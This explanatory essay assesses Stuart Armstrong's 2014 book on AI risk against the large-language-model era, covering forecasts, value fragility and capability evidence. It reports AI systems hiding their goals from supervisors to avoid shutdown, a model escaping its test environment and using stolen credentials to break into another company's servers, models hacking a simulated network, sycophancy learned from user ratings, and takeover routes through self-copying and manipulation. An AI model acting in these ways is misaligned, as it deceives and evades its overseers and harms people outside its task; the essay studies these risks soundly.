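# Stuart Armstrong's "Smarter Than Us" (2014) and how its claims have held up in the era of large language models

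## What the book argues

Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014) is a short popular book about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Armstrong, a mathematician by training, was then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. He worked on formal decision theory, the risks and possibilities of AI, and anthropic probability, the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists at a particular place and time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the theory of superintelligent machines, commissioned and published the book.

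Armstrong's book was released on 1 February 2014 and is 51 pages long, according to its store listing. MIRI announced it in *New eBook* on 17 February. Buyers could choose what to pay for the download, including nothing, and MIRI put the proceeds into its research. The book was meant for people new to the subject and requires no knowledge of mathematics or computing. MIRI had, in effect, commissioned an argument that the world needs more of the work MIRI does. This helps to explain why the last chapter is an appeal to the reader, though it is no objection to the argument.

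Armstrong sets out his argument in a sentence quoted on Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*. He argues that human-level AI is plausible, that it could become extremely powerful, that programming it safely means solving many problems in ethics and mathematics, and that present expertise is "far from adequate for the task". He uses "AI" to mean human-level AI, a machine that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. The argument depends on both the second and third claims, because badly chosen goals would be only a nuisance in a weak machine, and a powerful machine would be good news if safe goals were easy to write.

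### From armoured bears to moral philosophy

After an opening story, the argument begins in chapter 2, "Strength versus Intelligence". The Terminator, the killer robot of the 1984 film, frightens people because it resembles the predators their ancestors met on the savanna. Armstrong calls it "nothing but an armed and armored bear", and people have long known how to deal with bears. But they have never faced an opponent that thinks better than they do. MIRI's version of the argument is that humans steer the future because they are the smartest species, so whatever becomes smarter will steer it instead.

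That August, Armstrong (2014) backed the point with a comparison in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, an article that makes much the same argument. The human brain is not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, yet there are several billion humans with an industrial civilisation and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees with wooden tools, and humans now decide whether many other species survive. The comparison supports his point a little less than it seems to. It took millions of people, using what earlier generations had written down, to reach the moon, so a machine as intelligent as one person would not automatically have the power of the whole species. Armstrong therefore needs a reason to expect machines to multiply and improve. He has one, but he first has to explain what he means by intelligence.

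Armstrong defines intelligence in chapter 3 as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal. A machine doesn't have to be conscious or think as people do to meet this definition, but it must succeed in many settings, which rules out a chess program that can do nothing else. The definition doesn't specify the goals, so an agent can be highly intelligent whatever it pursues, and most of the problems in the later chapters follow from this.

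Chapter 4 is about power, and the August article sets out the reasoning. Computers that reach human level at a task tend to pass it quickly. A cheap calculator beats the best human mind at long division, and by 2014 chess matches between people and computers had been one-sided for a decade. A machine that is pure software can also copy itself, train each copy at computer speed and link the copies into what Armstrong calls an "AI super committee", with an Edison, a Caesar and a Plato among its members. If a problem needs brute force, it can make millions more copies. Such a machine would have many routes to power. It could play the stock market, replace most service workers, run economies that come to depend on it, hack most of the world's computers, or give everyone a personal assistant and influence people one at a time. Armstrong goes further in the book, where he thinks one superhuman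 skill would probably be enough to gain power. In the article, the AI can copy itself "without limit", which ignores the computers the copies would need to run on, but the argument would work just as well with a limit of some millions.

Chapter 5, "Talking to an Alien Mind", moves from power to control. Computers do what people tell them, which may not be what people meant, and people are bad at giving them instructions. Armstrong notes that even the best software has about one error in every ten thousand lines of code. In the article he imagines a spam filter that becomes intelligent and powerful. It could fulfill its task of reducing spam by killing all the spammers or shutting down the internet. No human assistant would need a warning against either, because humans understand the unspoken conditions that come with an order.

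Armstrong argues that a machine might know what its makers had in mind but would still have no reason to care, since "its motivation is its programming, not what the programming should have been". This is his answer to the objection that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what they intended. He adds that the machine would have a reason to hide the mismatch between its goals and theirs while it was weak, because it could not achieve its goals if people switched it off. Much of the book depends on this distinction between understanding what people want and being motivated by it. The distinction assumes that programmers have fixed the machine's motivation before it understands anything.

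The next three chapters cover what the programmers would have to write. Armstrong argues that human values are complex and fragile (a small omission can ruin nearly everything), that people are unsure what they really want, and that every part of the specification has to be right. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, he concludes that anyone who wants to "program a safe AI" must apparently "solve nearly all of moral philosophy". He wants the machine to be "much, much more moral than us", because no human has ever held as much power as it would. He also has little faith in human supervision, because the AI would in time predict its supervisors' every move and could manipulate them, while people handed it more and more of their decisions.

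Chapter 9, "Listen to the Sound of Absent Experts", is about the shortage of people equipped for this work. Chapter 10 is a summary, and in chapter 11, "That's Where You Come In", Armstrong asks for the reader's help. He concludes that somebody should be doing this work and that hardly anyone was in 2014.

### A machine whose code can be read

In the story in chapter 1, a Terminator confronts a true AI, a piece of software with no body to fight with. The Terminator inspects the AI's code and concludes that the AI cannot lie. The scene is a joke about brawn and brains, but it also assumes that honesty is something a reader can find in the program, and that the AI's goals are there too because somebody wrote them. The same assumption underlies the phrase "program a safe AI" and the worry about errors per line of code. This was a common way to picture AI in 2014.

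Engineers do not build today's leading systems that way. *There's no I in AI* (2024), from CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, illustrates the difference with two ways to make a program that plays a simple board game. A programmer can encode the rules of good play by hand. Alternatively, the machine can play many games, adjust a weight for each move according to whether the game ended in a win or a loss, and afterwards always choose the move with the highest weight. A person can work out why the encoded program made a decision. The learned program may find moves that nobody had thought of, but it cannot explain them. CWI adds that neither program is truly intelligent, though this matters little under Armstrong's definition, which counts only results.

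A large language model, the basis of today's leading AI systems, is a learned program on an enormous scale. It is a neural network: a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose outcome depends on billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. CWI's *There's No I in AI* (2026) approaches the subject through letter counts, which are enough to generate text of a crude statistical kind. The real thing works with words and pieces of words, called tokens, and takes account of everything that came before. At each point in a text the network gives every possible next token a probability. Training compares this guess with the token that actually follows and imposes a penalty,

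loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it).

The penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict text well, a network has to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal about what people care about, none of which anyone enters by hand.

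At this stage the network only continues text, and it will continue a cruel text as readily as a kind one. So developers train it further. In the commonest method, training on human preferences (often called RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback), people look at two answers to the same request and choose the better. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

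probability that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and if A leads by two points, judges choose it about 88 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to favour answers with high scores. They can also write principles in ordinary language and have a model judge answers against them. The purpose of both methods is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people want it to.

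Finally, developers can turn the model into an agent. A fairly simple program gives the model a task and some tools, carries out the commands it writes, and feeds the results back to it as text, repeating this until the task is done. Such a system can act in the world in ways its makers never intended. Fortune (2026) reported in July that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

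A Terminator that inspected such a system would find quite readable code for multiplying the weights together and adjusting them in training. But whether the model lies depends on the weights themselves, which are a very long list of numbers. Researchers can work out what some of them do and test how the model behaves, but neither method yet supports a verdict of "cannot lie".

This changes Armstrong's argument in two opposing ways. A language model learns a great deal about what people mean from text before anyone trains it to be helpful. In the book, the goals come first and the understanding comes too late to matter. With the order reversed, developers can try to train the model to act on the understanding it already has, without defining human welfare in code. But the programmers in the book at least know which goals they wrote, while developers who train a model know only which behaviour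 they rewarded. An honest model and one that has only learned to look honest to its judges can earn the same reward. Armstrong's warning about machines that hide their aims therefore applies even without hand-written goals and, if anything, is harder to deal with when nobody can look up the system's goals.

### Forecasts with dates, forecasts with conditions, and hard problems

Before the book came out, Armstrong had helped to devise a method for testing arguments like his own. It appears in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), which a journal had accepted by April 2013, according to the paper's publication record. The paper counts any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sorts predictions into four types. Timelines give dates. Scenarios describe what will follow if some condition holds. Plans are claims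 that a certain method will reach a certain goal. "Issues and metastatements" cover obstacles, impossibility results and claims about the field as a whole. Scenarios and plans both have an if-then form and can be grouped together for the book's purposes, which leaves dated forecasts, conditional forecasts and claims that a problem is hard.

A dated forecast can be checked once the date passes, provided the forecaster said what would count. The paper's example is Alan Turing's estimate that by 2000 machines would have a 30 per cent pass rate in his test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Armstrong gives no date for his thesis. He says that human-level AI is "plausible", and his own research had found experts' timelines unreliable. Because his claim has no deadline to miss, he deserves little credit for it if human-level AI arrives.

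Most of Armstrong's claims about power are conditional. He argues that if a machine reaches human level at some skill, it will soon surpass it, and that if it surpasses humans in the skills that matter, it or the people who control it will come to dominate. These claims can be tested only where their conditions have been met. Machines reached human level in chess and arithmetic long ago, but for "social abilities" or "economic ability", two of the skills Armstrong names, human level must first be defined. "Soon" and "dominate" also need definitions. Where a condition was met only recently, the predicted result may be absent just because too little time has passed.

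Claims of difficulty are harder to test, because failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that it is hard and no evidence that anyone needs to solve it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for the part of a philosophical claim that experience could contradict, without making the claim stronger or weaker. They try this on an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who held that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. They extract the more modest claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. Treated the same way, Armstrong's sentence about moral philosophy becomes something like the claim that nobody will build a powerful AI that behaves acceptably in a wide range of situations while most of moral philosophy remains unsettled, which a single such AI would refute.

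The paper also recommends uncovering a prediction's hidden assumptions, including ones the predictor was unaware of. In the book, the obvious candidate is the assumption that a machine gets its values from somebody writing them in. A critic can accept that moral philosophy is as hard as Armstrong thinks and still deny that it must be solved before AI can be made safe.

One of the paper's case studies concerns the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that AIs of almost any design would develop certain potentially dangerous behaviours. The three authors judged his work much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must. Some of Armstrong's own sentences in the book are open to the same correction. He writes that an AI "will be compelled" to change people's preferences, and that people will "inevitably" be out of the loop for all but a few key decisions.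 A single powerful AI that left people in charge of their decisions would disprove the second claim as written, but hardly anything would disprove it if "could" replaced "inevitably".

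## How soon human-level AI would come and how powerful it would be

Armstrong put no date on his thesis in *Smarter Than Us*. In *AI risk, executive summary*, a two-page summary of the book's argument that he wrote for journalists, he said only that there were "great uncertainties over the timeline". He had been more specific in 2007, when he predicted that AI would arrive in 2207. By 2012, when he released the collection of forecasts described in *AI timeline prediction data*, he no longer stood by that date, but he included his prediction and classed himself as a non-expert.

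In *How We're Predicting AI*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Armstrong (2012) gave an 80 per cent chance that human-level AI would arrive in "something like 5 to 100 years", or between 2017 and 2112. If he left 10 per cent on either side of that range and spread the rest evenly over the years between, he gave human-level AI about an 18 per cent chance of arriving by 2026, so neither its arrival by now nor its absence would count against him much. He meant the range to be wide, since he was arguing for more uncertainty. When a listener asked whether that meant expecting AI later, he replied that AI could come sooner or later than expected, since a crucial insight might arrive tomorrow.

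He repeated this in The Next Web's *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all* (2014), an interview from the month after the book came out. He said AI of the programmed kind might be centuries away, but anyone who thought it might come in a century should also think it might come in five years. Somebody could find a neat algorithm, feed it a lot of data and discover that it generalised well, though he thought this unlikely to happen soon. Large language models came about in roughly this way, but through years of building steadily larger models rather than with what Armstrong called a "poof".

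He was more confident about dates for whole-brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running a copy of it as software), because engineers at least know what they would have to build. In Metro US's *Will the rise of artificial intelligence mean the end of civilization?*, he said that it should be available from 2070 if it is possible at all, with predictions ranging from 2040 to 2110. It is too early to check those dates, but other approaches to human-level AI have so far advanced further than emulation.

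### The forecasts Armstrong collected, and a mislabelled column

Armstrong's distrust of predicted dates for human-level AI came from research with Kaj Sotala of MIRI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) first explains why such forecasts are likely to be bad. Experts judge well when a problem breaks into parts and, above all, when they soon find out whether they were right. People who predict human-level AI get no such feedback. Many of them also confuse what the paper calls grind with insight. Grind is work that gets done if enough people keep at it. Its timing is fairly predictable, as with the steady improvement of computer chips. A forecaster who calculates when computers will match the brain's processing speed and expects AI to arrive then has predicted the grind but left out whatever insight is needed to make a fast computer intelligent.

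As an example of insight, Armstrong asked his audience whether anyone could guess when somebody would solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. It was solved in November 2026, with the help of AI. Large language models have also blurred the distinction between insight and grind. Enlarging a network and its training data is mostly grind, but it produced many abilities that had each seemed to need a separate insight.

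The data came from the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), whose researchers had found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year for which the forecaster gave even odds. The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Of the 62 predictions marked as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 marked as non-expert (39 per cent). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and from those that had already failed. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 testable predictions fell within five years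 of the forecaster's expected death.

The most common answer, 15 to 25 years, means 2029 to 2039 if counted from the book's publication in 2014. The paper presents this answer as a habit of forecasters and does not endorse it. Someone who gave it in 2014 may still be right, because a guess that people repeat every decade will probably be right in one of them.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, pointed out that the published spreadsheet has no column for who is an expert. It has eight columns for how a forecaster arrived at a date, such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" or "expert authority". The "expert authority" label is on 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts in the paper. But the label seems to mean that an expert gave an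 opinion without further reasons, or that a non-expert relied on what experts thought. The paper had therefore compared one mixture of experts and non-experts with another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both groups, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Sotala suggested that it came from using this label to identify experts.

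Armstrong then supplied a new breakdown, which sorts the forecasters by what they do.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, so the claim that expertise makes no difference has lost its support. This doesn't show that the experts know more, because the groups are small and, as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes, optimists are more likely to become experts in the first place. The correction doesn't affect the argument from missing feedback or the wide scatter of dates, which doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others". AI Impacts judges AI forecasts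 to be less reliable than many other kinds but potentially fairly informative. Armstrong was more critical in 2014, when he told The Next Web that there was "no reason to suspect that these experts know what they're talking about".

### How later forecasts have fared

Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, observed from one of Grace's charts that the median forecast for human-level AI had moved back by about a year for every year that passed. More recently, forecasts have moved earlier. The expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus fell by four years in a single year, reaching 2033 by 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by two MIRI researchers. According to the same page, superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance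 of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. MIRI's researchers have an obvious interest in cases where AI came early, and anyone who makes enough forecasts will sometimes see an event they thought unlikely happen.

The experts look better in a broader check. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* took 32 milestones from a survey that Grace had run six years before ChatGPT's release, compared the experts' median dates with what had happened, and judged them "just right" overall. This fits Armstrong and Sotala's theory quite well, even though it sounds like a rebuttal. The survey asked about specific tasks, many of them only a few years off, so the problem had already been broken into parts for the experts.

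Forecast dates for human-level AI as a whole still depend heavily on how the question defines it. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 50 per cent chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13 per cent chance by 2070 for AI that could cheaply and fully replace human labour, or that would transform the world about as much.

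Experts still disagree about timelines, even with working systems to study. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Tom Reed's (2026) summary of an interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, told the same podcast that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away. In Robert Wiblin's summary, Ord asks for plans that would work whether it came next year or after 2040. Armstrong's advice to widen the error bars on such forecasts still looks sound fourteen years later.

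### From human level to superhuman

In a passage quoted on Goodreads, Armstrong argues that an AI with human-level social, technological or economic ability would "likely soon" reach a superhuman level, above that of the best people. In *AI risk, executive summary*, he reasons that once software is good enough to compete with people at all, computers' advantages in speed, memory and patience often make them better than people, and faster computers then increase that lead.

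The board game Go was an early test. Readers who commented on Armstrong's summary pointed out that the best programs still needed a head start of about four stones against top professionals. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and people have not been competitive with the best programs since.

AI has progressed the same way in mathematics, which is much less like a game. The Olympiad medal of July 2025 was for problems that gifted teenagers can solve and whose answers the examiners already know. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely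 new construction. AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November. It had gone from school competitions to a problem that had been open for 167 years in about sixteen months, which is "soon" on any reasonable reading.

Progress in software is easier to put on a scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put this at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it had been about an hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it grows tenfold in a year, since

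2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

A 27-hour horizon is not superhuman in itself, because skilled people can do tasks of that length and the model fails half of them. But METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation.

These abilities are uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. Schneider uses it to challenge the assumption that AI moves in a line from narrow skills to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. This criticism doesn't affect Armstrong's claim, which is about one skill at a time, but it does weaken his definition of human-level AI. He had noticed the difficulty in 2012, when a questioner brought up Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer. Armstrong suspected that many older forecasters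 would have assumed that such a machine must have human-level AI behind it. If AI's skills remain this uneven, most of them will be far above human level by the time the weakest one reaches it, and there may never be a year in which human-level AI arrives.

AI researchers surveyed around the time of the book gave superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 75 per cent chance within thirty, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. Armstrong's "soon" could cover either period. If it meant within five years, for example, his claim would hold for Go and mathematics, and it could be properly tested for social and economic ability once people agreed how to measure them.

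### From one skill to a dominated world

In the passage on Goodreads, Armstrong then makes the bolder claim that an AI with any one of the three skills at a superhuman level is "quite likely" to "quickly come to dominate our world". He concludes, without the earlier hedges, that "we can assume" domination by "AIs or AI-empowered humans" if even one of the skills gets into a computer. If two steps each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that both are right is 64 per cent, which is too low to justify an assumption.

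Hacking is the best place to look for evidence, because it is one of Armstrong's routes to power and AI's skill at it has been measured. In *AI risk, executive summary*, he imagines an AI that copies itself into the computers it takes over and uses them for further attacks, until it is almost impossible to destroy. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April. The test conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access. Still, this is close to the skill that Armstrong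 had in mind, and no AI has used it to take over most of the world's computers. The result is only days old, so the absence of a takeover is little evidence yet about whether "quickly" was right.

A more serious problem is that most of Armstrong's routes to power assume that no other AI is as capable. An AI that alone could predict the stock market would get very rich, but if five banks had the same AI, their trades would move prices until there was little left to predict. Similarly, a superhuman AI hacker is less alarming if defenders can use the same system for $168.

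His argument from copying has a similar gap. He told The Next Web that one human-level AI, copied a hundred times, trained in a hundred professions and copied a hundred times again, would supply ten thousand skilled employees in perhaps a week. He expected near-total unemployment to be the first effect. The process has turned out to be even easier, since one language model can work in many professions without separate training for each, but mass unemployment has not followed. One reason may be that the copies share the same weaknesses, so all ten thousand get stuck at the same point. An expert quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* expects thousands or even millions of such bottlenecks, many of them visible only once everything around them has sped up.

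Rival AIs would offer little protection if one AI got far enough ahead of the rest. That would most likely happen through AI speeding up AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

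Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. But a few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). A doubled pace at one company gives Armstrong some support, though the support would be much stronger if that company's lead were growing from one model to the next.

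The phrase "AI-empowered humans" makes the claim even harder to refute. The most powerful people of any period use its best technology, and in 2014 one could already have said that computer-empowered humans dominated the world. Armstrong can count his prediction as correct if a government or company that relies on AI becomes more powerful than its competitors, or if the AI pushes its owners aside. These are very different outcomes, and only the second requires a machine with goals of its own. To be worth testing, the claim has to be something like a prediction that within ten years of an AI becoming superhuman at one of the three skills, whoever controls it, or the AI itself, will be able to overrule everyone who lacks it. Nothing close to that has happened as of December 2026, though the ten years have barely begun.

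Armstrong also predicted that people would be "out of the loop for all but a few key decisions". This should happen first in programming, since AI is better at it than at most jobs and the companies that build AI are the keenest to use it. Google DeepMind's figures are mixed. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

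How much control people have kept depends on what "steer" means. It could mean redesigning a change that the AI got wrong, or typing one line and approving the result unread. Someone who only does the second is already out of the loop in the sense that worried Armstrong. It would be more informative to measure how often people overrule the AI and whether the product is better when they do.

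## Whether human values must be written out exactly

Armstrong's claims about power would be less worrying if it were easy to give a powerful machine good goals. He argues that it is hard because computers obey instructions literally and human values are complex and fragile, so doing so would require solving nearly all of moral philosophy.

To explain the first step, Armstrong writes in a passage on Goodreads that human brains evolved to understand other humans, which is why it takes years of study to learn to program. When people talk to each other, they leave most of what they want unsaid. *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a popular statement of the same argument, describes a man in Oxford who wanted to buy a bike the same day and had a remote assistant in India search for one. Her first list covered the whole world, the next had mostly expensive bikes in Oxford, and later ones had children's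 bikes and then adult bikes that needed repair. Each time, the man had left out a condition because it seemed too obvious to mention.

The list of conditions grows when more is at stake. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI imagines a device that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the device throws her out of the building. If the person also asks for her to be alive, she may still come out horribly burned. Yudkowsky thinks a list of everything the person would care about would be finite but very long.

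### How one error could cost nearly everything

The claim that human values are fragile is stronger than the claim that they are complex. In its announcement of Armstrong's book, MIRI said that in some cases, if programmers define one piece of human values wrongly, such as consciousness, the outcome has roughly 0 per cent of the value they intended instead of 99 per cent.

As an illustration, suppose that a good future has 100 equally important parts, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete). If the parts add up, the value of the future is

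V = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀₀) / 100,

and losing one part leaves 99 per cent. If they multiply,

V = v₁ × v₂ × … × v₁₀₀,

and losing one leaves nothing, however good the other 99 are.

Consciousness fits the second formula well, and of the examples MIRI could have picked, it best suits MIRI's claim. Most people would see very little value in a world full of art, friendship and laughter in which nobody experiences anything. But a world without chess would be nearly as good as one with it, and the same is true of most things people enjoy.

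The argument works even if the parts are added rather than multiplied, provided the machine is a strong optimiser, meaning that it searches very widely for whatever scores highest on its stated goal and has the power to bring it about. Suppose the machine has 100 units of resources to spend. Each part needs one unit to be complete and gains nothing from more, so the best plan is to spend one unit on each. The programmer makes one mistake, which is to give the machine 1.01 points for every unit it spends on part 1, forgetting that people can have enough of it. Spending one unit on each part then scores 100.01 points, and spending everything on part 1 scores 101. The machine therefore spends everything on part 1, and the result has 1 per cent of the true value of the best plan.

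If the machine were weaker and could move only five units away from the even plan, the same mistake would cause a loss of 5 per cent. A goal can therefore work acceptably for years in weak systems and fail badly in a strong one, which is the best reason to take fragility seriously.

Some mistakes would do little harm. If the programmer had believed that part 1 needed 1.1 units instead of one, the machine would have moved only a tenth of a unit, causing a loss of 0.1 per cent. Armstrong must therefore also assume that programmers cannot tell the disastrous errors from the harmless ones in advance. That is plausible for something as large as human values, though programmers could also reduce the danger by not building machines that maximise anything so thoroughly.

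The last step, that programmers must solve moral philosophy, is the weakest. Even if values are as fragile as MIRI suggests, programmers need to do this only if they have to define the values themselves. They might instead have the machine learn values from people, direct it to do whatever people would want after careful thought, or give it a limited job that requires no theory of the good life. Armstrong answers the last idea by arguing that an AI with unprecedented power has to be much more moral than a human, but this assumes that somebody has already given it that power.

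### Goertzel's objection and Armstrong's reply

Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has long tried to build human-level AI, criticised this step within weeks of the book's release. His review, *Saving the World with Analytical Philosophy*, appeared in H+ Magazine on 28 February 2014, and a commenter reproduced parts of it under *GO FAI a Kite!* (2014), a blog post scornful of the whole field. Goertzel called the book elegant and worth reading but found some of its core ideas "highly unrealistic". He wrote that Armstrong seriously seemed to believe that formalising human values, so that programmers could build them into an AI, was likely to save the world, and added, "I really doubt it!"

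Armstrong replied that he expected such philosophy to break the problem into smaller ones, such as how to keep an AI's goals stable, how to limit its impact on the world and how to model fuzzy human concepts. It would solve some of these, ideally with solutions that engineers could add to any design, and make clear what remained unsolved. It would also expose hidden assumptions in other people's proposals, so that they could discard the naive proposals and improve the rest.

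This research programme is sensible, but much smaller than the book's. A philosopher could deliver everything on the list without settling most of moral philosophy. Goertzel had doubted whether philosophy would be enough, and Armstrong in effect defended its usefulness instead. His reply was also compatible with what happened next, because a method for modelling fuzzy concepts doesn't have to come from philosophers.

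### What language models learned without definitions

A current language model will do better with the bike than the assistant did, because it will assume that the buyer wants a working, adult-size bike at a reasonable price, or it will ask. Nobody wrote down these conditions for it or formalised ethics before it could advise someone on how to break bad news to a friend. It learned what buyers usually want and how to give such advice from text and from training on human preferences. For everyday requests, the first step of Armstrong's argument no longer holds, because a computer can now respond to what people mean.

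Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's researchers should have become more optimistic as a result. His argument was about value specification, which he defined as producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. He did not accuse the researchers of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values, though many readers thought he had. A machine that understands values doesn't by itself solve the specification problem, because it might lie about what it knows or not reveal it. But people could ask GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, whether an outcome was good or bad and usually get a reasonable answer. In principle, they could then use those answers as the goal of another system. Barnett did not claim that anyone had solved the separate problem of getting that system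 to pursue the goal.

Barnett quoted a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, to show that MIRI had once considered specification hard. Soares retold the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect AIs in the near future to fail dramatically at such a task.

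His evidence is mixed, however. A MIRI research agenda that he also quoted says it is implausible for anyone to write out a person's full intentions, even for a simple task. It compares this to writing a rule that recognises cats in pictures, and concludes that machines should learn values from examples, as they learn to recognise cats. So MIRI had already recommended something like the approach developers took. Armstrong's sentence about moral philosophy does not allow for that approach, and Barnett's argument counts more against that sentence than against the agenda.

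Timing may explain part of the mistake. Barnett suspected that MIRI's researchers had expected machines to master language only shortly before reaching human-level intelligence, too late to help with alignment. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language abilities so early.

Yudkowsky and Soares rejected the rest. Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay had never been about what a superintelligent machine could understand or predict. He said complexity matters because it describes what developers have to get the machine to want. Soares pointed out that he had warned in the abstract of his paper on value learning that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. He also denied that GPT-4's good answers solved the specification problem. He argued that it is easy to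 know that somebody should call an ambulance if a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but much harder to find a goal that remains good when a very powerful machine pursues it.

In the 100-unit illustration, for example, a model that has learned from human judgements will have seen many cases in which people spent one or two units on part 1, and none in which they spent all 100. It could agree with people in every tested case and still approve the plan that ruins everything, and a strong optimiser would look for such a plan. Barnett replied that GPT-4 understood far subtler points of morality than Soares's example suggested, and that it could nearly match what ordinary people could do. But ordinary people have never had to judge plans from a machine that searches for mistakes in their judgement.

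Barnett asked for a moral task that people could do but AI models would still fail at in, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether its answer would direct them towards people's considered judgement instead of a list of good things. He admitted that this test was only loosely related to the ability they were debating. If neither side can name a good test, the disagreement about strong optimisers will probably continue until someone builds such a system.

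Barnett seems to be right about specifying human values to the standard of an ordinary person, which is more than Armstrong expected anyone to achieve without philosophy. Soares is right that this standard may be too low for a very powerful machine. The dispute doesn't affect Armstrong's other claim, that a machine can know what its makers meant and have no reason to care, because Barnett accepts that this could be true.

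### Whether models act on what they know

A good deal of evidence now bears on that claim. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and praise bad ideas, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had begun to reward the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. People like praise, so they may approve of a model that doesn't help them. The episode was a mild case of the problem Soares describes, and users noticed it quickly because flattery is easy to see.

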